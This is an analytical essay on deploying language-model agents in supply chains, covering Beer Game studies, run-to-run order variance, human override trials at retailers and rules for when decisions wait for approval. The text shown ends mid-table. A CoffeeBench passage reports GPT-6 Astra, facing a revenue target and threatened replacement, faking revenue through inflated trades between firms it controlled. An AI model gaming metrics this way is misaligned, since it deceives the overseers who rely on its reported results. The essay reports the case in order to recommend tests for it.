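The 80% reduction compares the agents' cost of 652 with the human teams' mean of 3,207, but four teams with costs between 4,700 and 8,800 raise that mean. The reduction is 62% against the median team and 6% against the best team. GPT-5 mini without extra help cost a third less than the mean team and 23% more than the median one. The researchers also left out a twelfth team, whose total was 208,920. Including it would have made the human results look far worse, so the omission did not favor the agents, but it removed the worst human result from a study that is largely about worst results.

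The records contain other inconsistencies. The text attributes the 80% to Qwen-3 4B, while the results table labels the same model Qwen2.5 3B. The paper gives the student average for the 25-week game as 6,739, but the six totals it includes average 6,239. The best of those six teams finished at 1,583, almost exactly the average of Qwen-3 4B without extra help. Agents can clearly play this game better than most student teams, but the 80% figure depends heavily on the choice of comparison.

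### Small changes that need a new test

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues also varied the information the agents received. Telling every tier the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38% across all the models they tried. Adding five weeks of demand history and an analysis of its volatility cut GPT-4o mini's costs by 69%, but the more advanced models did worse with this extra information than with current demand alone. Inventory data, which usually help human players, often made the order swings larger.

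The wording of the instructions also affected costs. When the researchers replaced "minimize total costs" with an instruction to minimize the weighted average of backlog and holding costs, GPT-4o mini's costs fell by 44%. In the 20-week game, the new wording raised GPT-5 mini's cost by 22%, from 2,142 to 2,620, and the best model's by 70%, from 728 to 1,236. It lowered Llama 4 Maverick's by 15%. These results contradict the researchers' claim that the effect on advanced models is negligible.

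A company should test the agent again, as if it were new, after adding an instruction or a data field or updating the model. It should also do so when the model's provider makes an update without being asked.

### Agent bullwhip

To measure the classical bullwhip effect, one follows a single game through time. Agent bullwhip compares many games in the same week. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues define it through the ratio

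Ψ = variance of a tier's orders across runs ÷ variance of the next tier down's orders across runs

Both variances are for the same week and the same customer demand. If Ψ is above 1, the agents' decisions become less consistent further up the supply chain.

In an invented example, the retailer orders 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 cases in week 15 of five identical games, so the variance is (1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/5 = 0.4. The wholesaler orders 4, 8, 8, 8 and 12, with a variance of (16 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 16)/5 = 6.4. Ψ is 6.4 ÷ 0.4 = 16. Both tiers order 8 cases on average, so anyone who checked only the averages would miss the problem.

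Disagreement between runs can also grow over time. A second ratio measures this by dividing the variance of one tier's orders next week by its variance this week. In the 30 games with Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders differed little between runs, the wholesaler's more, and the distributor's and factory's most, and these differences grew as the weeks went by. A shadow run would miss this kind of failure, in which an agent that orders two cases too many in week 3 has different stock in week 6 and therefore makes a different decision.

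In the games described so far, demand jumped from four cases to eight, so the agents might have varied only in how they responded to that shock. To check this, the researchers kept demand at four cases a week throughout. The orders still differed between runs, and still differed more upstream and later in the game. Constant demand gives the chain no reason to change its orders, so the agents produced the disturbance themselves. The paper presents the test as removing differences in demand between runs, but every earlier run had also used the same demand.

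A simplified model in the paper's appendix shows why a little randomness matters so much. Each tier forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order it received and 1 − λ to its old forecast, and it aims for enough stock to cover θ weeks. Its target also moves up or down at random each week, with variance σ². If the target is accidentally five cases too high, the tier orders five too many this week and five too few the next, so even the first tier's orders have a variance of 2σ². Further up, the model gives

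variance at tier k ≥ 2σ² × (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹), with Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

For θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. With σ² = 1, the four tiers, from retailer to factory, have variances of at least 2, 7.2, 20.7 and 55.9. A much smoother forecast, with λ = 0.05, lowers Γ to 1.32 and the factory's minimum variance to 12.8. That minimum is still more than six times the retailer's, because each tier adds its own randomness to what it receives. The model assumes a fixed ordering rule with random errors, and language models may not behave that way.

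### Why voting did not help

A common way to make a language model's answers more consistent is to ask it the same question several times and take the most frequent answer. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues did this for every order, first with 10 answers and then with 100. The spread between runs did not shrink, and some orders were still extreme. Taking the median answer gave similar results.

They conclude that the model lacks a stable rule for ordering. It overreacts when it owes goods and fails to account for goods already on the way, and asking it more times produces more answers of the same kind. That explains why voting didn't produce good orders, but it doesn't fully explain why the results varied between runs, since a mistake the model made every time would be the same in every run.

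One possible explanation is that the model is often almost equally likely to give two different answers. Suppose it answers 8 cases 52% of the time and 20 cases 48% of the time. A vote over 100 answers then picks 8 only about two times in three, so games that start identically soon diverge. If the split is 60% to 40%, the same vote picks 8 about 98% of the time. A company can check for this by asking its agent for the same order 100 times and counting the answers. If two very different quantities come up about equally often, voting will not make the agent's orders consistent.

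### Training and a spending cap

The researchers then trained Qwen-3 4B on the game itself using group relative policy optimization. This method plays a group of games with the current model, compares the costs that follow each decision with those in the other games, and makes the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. Training used random demand, with averages between 5 and 20 cases a week. The test used the standard jump from four to eight, so the model could not memorise the test demand during training.

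The successful version trained one shared model across all four tiers, although each agent later saw only its own tier's data. Average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 13%, and the cost of the worst run from 2,847 to 1,353. No order reached 100 cases, but some could still have been far larger than demand, since customers never wanted more than eight cases a week.

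Training a separate model for each tier, using only that tier's costs, left orders erratic and led to a higher average cost than no training. A company that trains an agent only on its own warehouse's costs might get the same result, and a test covering only that warehouse would not reveal it.

The paper attributes the difference to information about costs across the whole chain, but its description of the experiment doesn't establish this. The researchers tried rewarding the shared model for low total cost and for low cost at each tier, and they report results from the second method, which worked better. The clearest difference from the failed version is therefore that the tiers learned together in one model. Companies would still have to pool their experience, and competitors or even close partners may refuse to do so.

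The other remedy, a hard limit that kept each agent's total spending to twice total customer demand, needs no training. For untrained Qwen-3 4B, it cut the average cost by 22%, the coefficient of variation from 26% to 12%, and the cost of the worst run by 45%. The table's mean, standard deviation and worst run for the cap are calculated from these percentages, as is the standard deviation after training.

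| Qwen-3 4B, 25 weeks | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst of 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1,585 | 406 | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | about 1,240 | about 150 | about 1,570 |
| Shared training | 952 | about 120 | 1,353 |

The cap produced most of the reduction in spread at almost no expense, while training lowered the average much further. Adding the cap to the trained model brought only a small extra gain.

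In the 20-week game, a cap lowered the average cost by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick, but by only 3% for the best model. The larger effect over 25 weeks fits the finding that differences grow with time, since there is more panic buying to prevent. However, this is uncertain because it is unclear which model played the shorter game.

The researchers set the cap knowing that customers would want 184 cases over the 25 weeks (4 × 4 + 21 × 8). A real company would not have this advantage. It would have to set its cap from a forecast, and the agent may need to spend more just when a surge in demand makes that forecast wrong. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a cap can be too loose to protect anyone or too tight to allow a proper response.

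### A score for autonomy

Trumpler and colleagues used the Beer Game to ask whether agents do better when they act more independently. They first needed a measure of independence. Their autonomy score counts the tasks an agent carries out, the share it set for itself (the initiative rate) and the share on which it consulted someone (the consultation rate):

autonomy score = w₁ × initiative rate + w₂ × (1 − consultation rate)

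The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If an agent carries out 20 tasks, sets 15 of them itself (a rate of 0.75) and consults a person on 3 (a rate of 0.15), then with equal weights it scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.80.

A company can compute the score from its logs and track it over time. If the consultation rate falls from 15% to 2% after a software update, the company should find out why. But the score depends on how finely an agent divides its work. An agent scores 0.50 if it receives three tasks, creates three more and asks a person three questions, each about a different task. If it instead creates twelve tasks for the same work and asks the same three questions, it scores 0.80. An order for ten units and an order for ten thousand also count as one task each.

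In each game, the researchers gave the agent at one tier one of five instructions, ranging from leaving all decisions to the user to acting with no user input. The other three tiers kept the middle setting. The researchers ran each instruction twelve times at each tier, for a total of 240 ten-week games. The next table shows how much a tier's cost changed as the autonomy score rose from 0 to 1. The p-value is the chance of a change at least this large if autonomy had no effect.

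| Tier | Mean cost | Change in cost per point | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€196 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€211 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€60 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€68 | 0.018 |

Costs fell with autonomy at the distributor and rose at the retailer, while the factory and wholesaler results could easily be chance. Autonomy scores ranged only from 0.33 to 0.97, and across that range costs fell by about €135 for the distributor and rose by about €44 for the retailer. Most scores were near the top of the range, so there are few games from which to judge the effect of low autonomy. A strict correction for testing four tiers would require a p-value below 0.0125, which neither the distributor nor the retailer result meets. However, a regression on all tiers together does support a trend along the chain (p = 0.015).

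Trumpler and colleagues suggest more autonomy for planning upstream and closer human control near the customer. Their experiment cannot support the second suggestion because it had no humans. When an agent asked for approval, a simple program always said yes, so no one stopped bad orders, corrected quantities or delayed decisions. The games compare agents that ask for approval with agents that don't, but they don't measure the value of human oversight. The differences in cost may come from the wording of the instructions.

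Their advice also conflicts with the findings on agent bullwhip. The distributor's and factory's orders differed most between identical runs, which is a reason to watch those tiers more closely. But much of that variation comes from the tiers below them, so a company might do better to stabilize the retailer's agent than to supervise the factory's.

The agents in these 240 games also played poorly. Their instructions set a target service level of at least 95%, but the retailers filled 29% of demand on average. The target may have been impossible to meet, since a retailer starts with 16 units, customers want 32 in the first four weeks, and a new order takes at least four weeks to arrive. Results about autonomy from agents that perform this badly may not hold for competent ones.

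### Newer models and longer simulations

Both Beer Game studies leave out most of what makes real supply chains hard to manage. They have one product, no alternative suppliers and no truck breakdowns, and the models tested are small or, by late 2026, old. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, which found that agents ordered more steadily than people, used the same game. According to *Business Arena* (2026), oversimplification is a general problem with business simulations, because simple ones are easier to score.

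*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested one agent as the retailer for 25 rounds while fixed equations ran the other tiers of the supply chain. It compared nine ways of organising the agent's reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss each order gave the lowest cost of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 (19,400) but the highest with GPT-4.1 (54,700). Asking DeepSeek-V3 to criticise and revise its own answers raised its cost from 25,400 to 46,700. The main results give a single cost for each combination of model and method, so some of these differences may be chance. Still, a company cannot assume that a method that worked with one model will work with another.

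Longer simulations of whole businesses have tested more recent models. *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket built on real product and sales data, found agents "far from stable". The agents gathered too little evidence, decided on superficial grounds and lacked a consistent long-term policy. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents had to run a simulated start-up for 500 days, and most leading models struggled to avoid going bankrupt.

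*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulates a coffee trade and is the closest test of current models to a supply chain. Two farms, two roasters and two retailers, each run by a language model, trade with each other for 90 days. One farm often ships late or sends less than was ordered, and bad weather, announced in advance, temporarily cuts the harvest. The researchers put each model they tested in charge of one roaster, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. The table shows the roaster's net income over three runs for some of the models and for a set of fixed rules.

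| Roaster run by | Mean net income | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | $3,541 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | $773 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | $1,424 |
| Fixed rules | $3,163 | $3,475 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | $24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | $1,021 |

Three of the eight models earned less than the fixed rules, so a recent model does not always beat a simple program. The top two earned more than four times as much as the rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 owed its lead partly to negotiating lower prices with farmers, which Sugiura and colleagues describe as largely a transfer from the farms. A high score for one company therefore does not mean the whole supply chain runs better.

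GPT-6 Astra earned slightly less than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but its results varied much less, which might make it the better choice for a cautious company. Three runs are too few to be sure, since they would miss a failure that occurs in one run out of ten 73% of the time (0.9³). A run costs $124 on average for all six agents, so 30 runs would cost about $3,700 and 300 runs about $37,000. The variation between runs also reflects random events and the behaviour of five other agents, as the large variation for the fixed rules shows. None of these newer simulations measures whether orders diverge from tier to tier between identical runs, so it is still unknown whether agent bullwhip persists in the strongest models.

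CoffeeBench includes another test that a company could copy. The researchers gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, more than any model had reached without a target, and said that whoever missed it would be replaced. When GPT-6 Astra ran both firms, they sold each other 30 kg of coffee at about 60 times the market price so that each could record the revenue. Such inflated trades occurred in all three runs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused every such offer. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades, and the agents then sought revenue by legitimate means such as selling below cost.

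An agent that must keep 95% of deliveries on time could find similar shortcuts, such as asking customers to accept later dates. Replaying ordinary months might never reveal this, because the agent can meet the target in those months without shortcuts. The company should also run a test in which the target can't be met without them, and review what the agent does.

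## What human reviewers add and what they get wrong

In the Beer Game experiment by Trumpler and colleagues, a program stood in for the human approver and accepted every proposal, whereas real buyers often reject them. Several retailers have measured what happens when staff override systems that set prices or order quantities, though none of these systems was a language-model agent. The overrides often lost money on average, but some kinds earned a good deal.

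### When a company ignores overrides

A company can measure the value of human overrides by ignoring some of them at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a trial at a retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* describes the set-up. Software used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to flag slow sellers for removal from each store's shelves. Buyers rejected more than half of these removals. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the others, in a trial covering more than 30,000 products. The stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable.

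For products in their growth stage, overrides instead raised profitability by more than 23%. A new product has no sales history for software to learn from, but buyers can ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, dealers replace its parts and order them directly from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers know how a new part is selling before the retailer does. In interviews, the researchers learned that buyers and suppliers regularly share this information.

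Most car parts are mature or in decline, so the losses from overrides outweighed the gains. If growth-stage products earned a hypothetical 10% of the retailer's profit, overrides would add 2.3% to total profit through those products and subtract about 8% through all the others. A retailer that accepted overrides only for growth-stage products would keep the gain and avoid the loss.

Every override in this trial kept a product that the software would have dropped. The 5.77% therefore measures the cost of keeping old stock, and it may not apply to a buyer who reduces an order that looks too large.

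*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two larger trials at the fashion retailer Zalando, covering around 700,000 products in total. Zalando's software sets a discount for each product in each country every week. Managers who know a category well, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace it with a deeper discount. In the first trial, Zalando ranked the managers' proposals by how their predicted profit margin compared with that of the software's own price, using the software's predictions. It then blocked a random part of the worse half without telling the managers. In the second trial, it blocked all overrides for a random part of the whole range. The table shows how blocking affected the products that managers wanted to reprice.

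| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides blocked | From the worse half only | Good and bad alike |
| Length | 15 days | 13 days |
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% probably starts from a small base, because the products in one half of the first sample would have made a loss with the overrides in place. The second trial is more informative about people. Huelden and colleagues split its overrides by predicted quality and found that blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, but that effect was not statistically significant. Good and bad overrides roughly cancelled out, so a company that looked only at the average would have concluded that its managers made no difference.

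One cause of the bad overrides is that a manager sets a single discount for every country, while the software sets a different one for each. The good overrides may succeed partly because managers can go beyond the software's built-in limits on discounts and week-to-week price changes. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando. The trials were also short for a seasonal business, and they may have missed the cost of clearing stock left unsold because of the higher prices.

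### Habit and the wrong number on the screen

*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines why managers overrode pricing software during seven clearance sales at the Spanish clothing chain Zara. The software recommended weekly price cuts to maximize revenue, and a 2008 pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Managers still made the final decision. In the winter sale of 2010, managers responsible for Zara's own stores followed 61% of the recommendations, and franchise managers followed 46%. Managers often cut prices that the software recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median cut managers made was about 20%.

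Managers kept lowering prices whenever stock looked unlikely to sell out by the end of the sale, as they had before the software arrived. Each additional week of predicted stock raised the chance that they would deviate from the software's recommendation by about one percentage point. Leaving a few items unsold sometimes brings in the most revenue, but the screen still showed stock and speed of sales most prominently.

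Zara tried to correct this by adding a revenue measure to the screen, which had no clear effect. A year later, Zara also showed managers their own result on that measure from the same week of the previous year, and the share of recommendations that franchise managers followed rose by about 9.5 percentage points. The increase was largest, at 15 points, among those who had followed the fewest. Zara made each change everywhere at once, so the researchers could only compare franchises with Zara's own stores, whose managers had helped to design the screen. This makes the cause of the increase less certain than it would be in a randomized trial.

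According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, managers who deviated more from the recommendations earned less revenue. This is a correlation, and some of the deviations may have resulted from poor sales. When clothes aren't selling in a country, revenue is low and the manager has a reason to cut prices.

Supermarket staff can misread a number in a different way, by mistaking sales for demand. Suppose a shop sells 30 ready meals and runs out at 15:00, but customers would have bought 45 by closing time. The ordering software estimates the missed sales and proposes 45 for the next day. An employee who sees only the 30 sales thinks 45 is too many and cuts the order, so the shop runs out again. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* looks for this mistake in 20,787 ordering decisions for packaged meat and ready meals at a European chain.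 The table shows the share of proposals that staff accepted or changed in the three stores of the main analysis.

| | Accepted | Reduced | Increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stockout in the past week | 79.3% | 14.6% | 6.1% |
| Stockout in the past week | 75.8% | 20.7% | 3.5% |

Staff reduced proposed orders more often after a product had run out, when they should if anything have ordered more. These reductions were also more likely than others to lead to a stockout. In simulations with further data, blocking them prevented some stockouts and raised the cost of holding stock only slightly. Most reductions would still be allowed, since 1,370 of the 1,780 were made when the product had not recently run out. Staff also tended to reduce unusually large orders. An unusually large order predicted a reduction better than a recent stockout did, but these reductions did less damage.

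People can also order too much in a crisis. *AI vs. Human Buyers* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared buyers at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba with learned policies whose orders were final. The policies led to lower stock and fewer stockouts. During the Covid lockdowns, buyers ordered far more than usual and still ran out more often. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* explains that suppliers took longer to deliver large orders. In an example from one of the researchers, an order of twice the normal size might take 30% longer and arrive 20% less complete. The algorithm had learned this relationship from suppliers' behaviour, while the buyers assumed that order size did not affect delivery.

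The four researchers, three of whom worked at Alibaba, estimated a gain of up to $31 million a year for goods that sell for $10 million a day, or about 0.85% of sales (31 ÷ 3,650). Alibaba used algorithms for slow-moving goods, such as toilet brushes, and left top sellers, promotions and contact with suppliers to its buyers.

A lockdown is a very unusual event, so leaving unusual cases to people is too simple a rule. But this lockdown lasted, on and off, for two years, and it appeared in data available to the algorithm. On the first morning of a strike, the only warning may be a phone call to a buyer, which would not appear in that data.

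### Knowledge that the system lacks

Store managers sometimes improve on ordering software because it leaves out some costs and benefits. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) analysed 19,417 combinations of item and store at a supermarket chain. Managers regularly moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. The software minimized certain costs but did not account for the work of unpacking deliveries or the extra sales that fuller shelves can bring. When these were counted as well, the managers' orders were better.

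The researchers then built a rule from the managers' changes that spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same stock. An override that people repeat every week therefore suggests that the software leaves out a cost. Once someone adds that cost, the managers no longer need to make the correction by hand.

People can also make up for a forecast that is merely slow. Li, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Replenishment Recommendation in Convenience Stores*, studied a chain that introduced a simple system, based on a moving average, in some of its stores. The service level rose by 2.9% without more stock, and managers spent 36.5% less time on orders. Managers often ordered popular items earlier than the system recommended, or in larger quantities. In interviews, they said they expected demand that the system had not yet picked up, which is plausible because a moving average reacts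 late. But the trial compared stores with and without the system, so the 2.9% is the combined effect of the system and the managers, and the effect of the system alone is unknown.

Alibaba has since built some of a buyer's common sense into its software. According to Columbia Business School, the newer version learns a target stock level and orders only enough to reach it, whereas earlier versions could order any quantity. It avoids large orders when the warehouse is full, which unrestricted versions did not always learn to do. By late 2025, it was managing more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. Software can also account for the people who carry out its decisions. The Olin Blog of Washington University describes a packing algorithm that predicts which orders will confuse workers and assigns those a larger box, since the extra cardboard costs less than the delays it prevents.

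Software can't easily replace knowledge that reaches people first, through a supplier's remark or a walk past an empty shelf. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* uses Sun and colleagues' distinction between overrides based on such information and overrides by people who don't understand the software's proposal. A company can roughly separate the two by asking for a short reason with each override. Someone can check a reason like "The supplier told me their press is down" a week later, but can't check one like "Looks too high." If overrides of the second kind keep losing money, the company can block them.

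### Approval without checking

Reviewers can override a system too often, but they can also accept its proposals without looking for evidence against them, a tendency called automation bias. A reviewer with this bias may approve a wrong order, or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite work by Dijkstra in which people preferred an algorithm's advice even when it was wrong, and a study by Snyder and colleagues in which busier workers relied on algorithms more. In their own data from Zara, each additional price to set in a product group made franchise managers 1.5 percentage points less likely to deviate from the software, but made managers of the company's own stores 2.6 points more likely to do so. Under pressure, the franchise managers left more to the algorithm and the store managers fell back on their old habit, neither of which requires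 more thought about any single price.

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a talk on a field experiment, describes store managers who postponed orders that the system recommended, rushed to place orders that it didn't, and inflated the quantities. They did this most where the system's forecasts were good. Where demand was hard to predict and the forecasts were poor, they tended to comply, which is the opposite of what a company would want. The suggested reason is that people trust themselves with easy decisions and defer on difficult ones. If that is common, a high approval rate on difficult cases is a bad sign, because reviewers may be deferring to poor forecasts.

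The way a company organises approval can also make it impossible to check individual decisions. At Zalando, a second group of managers must approve the first group's discounts. They review the discounts in batches that can contain thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount suits the country's targets. This may catch a mistake that affects a whole batch, but it would miss a single absurd price.

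None of these experiments involved a person supervising a language-model agent, where automation bias may be stronger. Ordering software displays a number, but a language model also writes a fluent argument for it. A reviewer who reads only that argument has no independent evidence to check it against, and it may be inaccurate, like the network description that scored so low for accuracy in AlMahri and colleagues' test. In Fortune (2026), the Alibaba executive Kuo Zhang lists trade tasks on which agents still fail, including after-sales disputes where the documents disagree and shipping routes with several legs. These tasks most need a proper check, but reviewers are also most likely to skip it because it means opening every document.

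Alert fatigue sets in when reviewers receive too many requests. In a hypothetical example, an agent sends a buyer 200 requests a day, two of which are wrong. A proper check takes five minutes, so checking them all would take more than 16 hours. The buyer has two hours, enough for 24 checks. If she picks those 24 at random and approves the rest unchecked, she catches 12% of the errors on average, or about one every four days (2 × 24/200 = 0.24 a day).

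Now suppose a filter sends her only 30 requests a day and lets the others proceed, including one of the two wrong ones. She can check 24 of the 30, so she catches 0.8 errors a day on average, more than three times as many as before. Real reviewers don't pick at random, and a good buyer may spot an odd request at a glance. But after weeks in which almost every request was fine, she has little reason to keep looking for errors.

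The approval rate won't show any of this, because if two of 200 requests contain errors, a perfect reviewer approves 99% and one who never looks approves 100%. The time spent on each approval is a better clue. If the typical approval takes four seconds and opening the supplier's confirmation takes thirty, most requests are being approved without anyone opening it. A company can also measure attention directly by planting errors, as it would in a replay, and using separate software to cancel any planted order the reviewer approves. If it plants 20 in a month and the buyer catches 6, her catch rate is 30%, though with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%.

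Loss of skill develops more slowly. At Alibaba, the number of products each buyer managed fell by 70% once algorithms took over the slow-moving goods. This spared buyers tedious work, but after a few years hardly anyone may remember how to order those goods by hand. The car-parts buyers' advantage on new products came from talking to suppliers, and they may lose it if they stop placing orders and have fewer reasons to call. Both are inferences, because none of the override studies tested whether people became worse at the work. A company can test for this by having buyers decide a small sample of cases each month before they see the agent's proposal, then scoring their decisions. This keeps buyers in practice, and a declining score would be an early warning that they are losing skill.

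### What an average does not measure

Based on the profit figures, companies may be right to remove reviewers for routine adjustments to mature products. But these trials measured average results on ordinary decisions over two weeks to a year, and companies often keep a reviewer to catch an error that happens once in several years.

Suppose an agent's decisions earn a retailer $10 million a year, and overrides reduce that by 5.77%, or $577,000. The agent also makes an $8 million mistake once every ten years on average. Reviewers who catch 80% of such mistakes save an average of $640,000 a year (0.1 × 0.8 × $8 million), slightly more than their overrides cost. Reviewers who catch 12%, like the buyer with 200 requests, save only $96,000. About nine in ten one-year trials, and almost all 15-day trials, would include no such mistake, so they would show the cost of overrides but no difference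 between the two groups of reviewers.

Automated systems occasionally make errors that a person would notice at a glance. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention a textbook that pricing algorithms listed at $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at £0.01, which cost many small vendors up to £100,000. Zhang warns that when thousands of businesses use similar agents, their mistakes could coincide. Mistakes can also coincide within one company. A wrong order for a single toilet brush is trivial, but a fault in software that orders for a million combinations of product and warehouse could cause many wrong orders at once.

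The trials also left other safeguards in place. Zalando's software kept its limits on discounts and weekly price changes while the company blocked managers' overrides, and the first trial covered only overrides that looked bad beforehand, to limit the risk. The results therefore support removing some people's power to adjust prices within limits, but not running an agent with neither limits nor reviewers.

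Filtering overrides by predicted profit, as Huelden and colleagues propose, favors those that the system's own data support. In the rare case that the data are wrong, the correct override looks like the worst one. This could happen at the warehouse where the agent ordered 9,000 units because a clerk had typed a lead time of 100 days instead of 10. If a buyer cut that order to 100 units, the filter would evaluate her change with the same false lead time, predict three months without stock and block it. To avoid this, the filter would need a second source for the lead time, such as the delivery date on the supplier's confirmation.

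Supermarket staff who cut any order larger than usual cause some stockouts on ordinary days, but they would probably also have cut the 9,000-unit order. A company could keep that protection and avoid those stockouts by letting staff stop only orders far above the normal size. It would then have to judge reviewers by how many deliberately planted errors they catch, because most years will have no real error to count.

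## Choosing which decisions wait for a person

A buyer who has time for 24 proper checks a day catches more errors if a filter sends her only the requests that most need her. The filter should hold a decision for approval when, on average per case,

loss prevented > reviewer's time + cost of delay + harm of wrong overrides

The average loss that review prevents is the chance that the agent's proposal is wrong, times the loss if it goes ahead, times the share of such errors that the reviewer catches. Suppose 2% of an agent's orders are wrong, a wrong order costs $5,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of them. Review then prevents an average loss of $80 per order (0.02 × $5,000 × 0.8). If review costs $45 per order ($10 for the reviewer's time, $20 for the delay and $15 for her wrong overrides), the order should wait for her. If a wrong order cost only $2,000, review would prevent an average loss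 of $32, which is less than the $45 it costs, so the agent should go ahead without it.

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) derives nearly the same rule mathematically. In its model, software passes a case to a person when the expected loss from automating it is at least the review fee plus the cost of making the queue one case longer. The model includes no cost for a reviewer's mistakes, but the trials in which retailers lost money through overrides suggest that a company should add one.

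*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a rule that is easier to program. The agent consults a person when its estimated chance of success is below a set level, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule requires no estimate of losses, but it ignores delay. The guide counts purchases among the irreversible actions that need explicit confirmation, so an agent would wait for approval to buy a $40 box of labels. It would also wait to book an express van, even if nobody could approve it in time.

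Neither rule accounts for errors that lead to further errors, as when an agent accepts a wrong lead time and uses it in every later order. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds this effect in a simple model. If a is the share of actions the agent takes without review, c the cost of reviewing one action, h the expected harm from an unreviewed one and β the strength with which errors spread, then

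cost per action = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

The company should review every action when the harm h is greater than the review cost c, whether or not errors spread. When h is smaller, it should review nothing if errors don't spread (β = 0), but if they do, the best share to review is usually between none and all. In the model's illustration, the agent should take 78% of actions alone when the harm is about a third of the review cost, but only 8% when it is four fifths. These figures correspond to β = 1.5 and are not estimates from data. The model also treats all actions as equally risky, whereas a company can choose which ones to review.

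### Five decisions compared

The next table applies the approval rule to five kinds of decision. All amounts are invented, and the reviewer again catches 80% of errors. The table splits the cost of asking into her time, the delay and her wrong overrides, in that order.

| Decision | Chance wrong × loss | Can the company undo it? | Deadline | Loss prevented | Cost of asking | Form of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
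| Rebook a carrier | 5% × $300 | For a fee, until pickup | 30 minutes | $12 | 10 + 40 + 5 = $55 | Afterwards, by sample |
| Move stock between warehouses | 10% × $1,200 | Not once the truck has left | 3 hours | $96 | 10 + 150 + 30 = $190 | Veto window |
| Repeat an order of the usual size | 2% × $200 | Until it ships | 1 day | $3 | 10 + 0 + 2 = $12 | Afterwards, by sample |
| Order from a new supplier | 10% × $50,000 | Hardly, after payment | 1 week | $4,000 | 200 + 500 + 300 = $1,000 | Approval |
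| Cancel a contract | 10% × $400,000 | No | 1 month | $32,000 | 1,000 + 1,000 + 3,000 = $5,000 | Approval |

Requiring a person to approve stock transfers would cost about twice as much as the losses it prevents, mainly because of the $150 cost of delay. A veto window that closes before the deadline avoids that cost, leaving $40 to prevent a loss of up to $96.

A wrong decision causes a smaller loss if it can be reversed. If the supplier lets the company cancel an order free of charge for a day, an error found within that day costs almost nothing. A person can then review the order after it is placed instead of approving it beforehand, which avoids delaying it.

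The classification applies only to decisions of ordinary size, so each row should have an upper limit in money or units. With such a limit, the mistaken order for 9,000 units would have waited for approval.

The row for a new supplier also changes if a production line is about to stop and the stoppage would cost $8,000 an hour. Waiting even half an hour too long would then cost as much as the losses that review prevents. A company can avoid this by approving a second supplier in advance. If it checks the supplier in a quiet month and agrees on prices and a maximum quantity, an emergency order from that supplier is a repeat order, which the agent can place alone.

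### Pricing the wait for one planner

The cost of delay is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on how many other cases are waiting. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on AI agents while they run, treats approval as a queue and notes that it fails if the wait lasts longer than the company can still undo the action cheaply.

The simplest version has one planner. Cases arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour, the planner can decide μ an hour, and she takes them in order. The time she needs for each case varies randomly around its average. From request to decision, a case then takes on average

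mean time in system = 1/(μ − λ)

With μ = 6, the average decision takes one hour at λ = 5 and five hours at λ = 5.8, so 16% more cases make each decision take five times as long on average. The chance that a decision takes more than t hours is e^(−(μ − λ)t), where e ≈ 2.718.

For the late truck reported at 13:00, a $1,200 transfer keeps the line running if ordered by 16:00, and a $4,500 van does so if ordered by 17:30. After 17:30, the loss grows by $8,000 an hour, up to $24,000. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the signal is false and the truck will be on time. An agent that acts at once spends $1,200 whether or not the signal is true. A reviewer who is always right costs $10 a case and orders nothing when the signal is false. The table shows the cost of waiting for her approval.

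| Step | λ = 5 | λ = 5.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by 16:00, at $1,200 | 95.0% | 45.1% |
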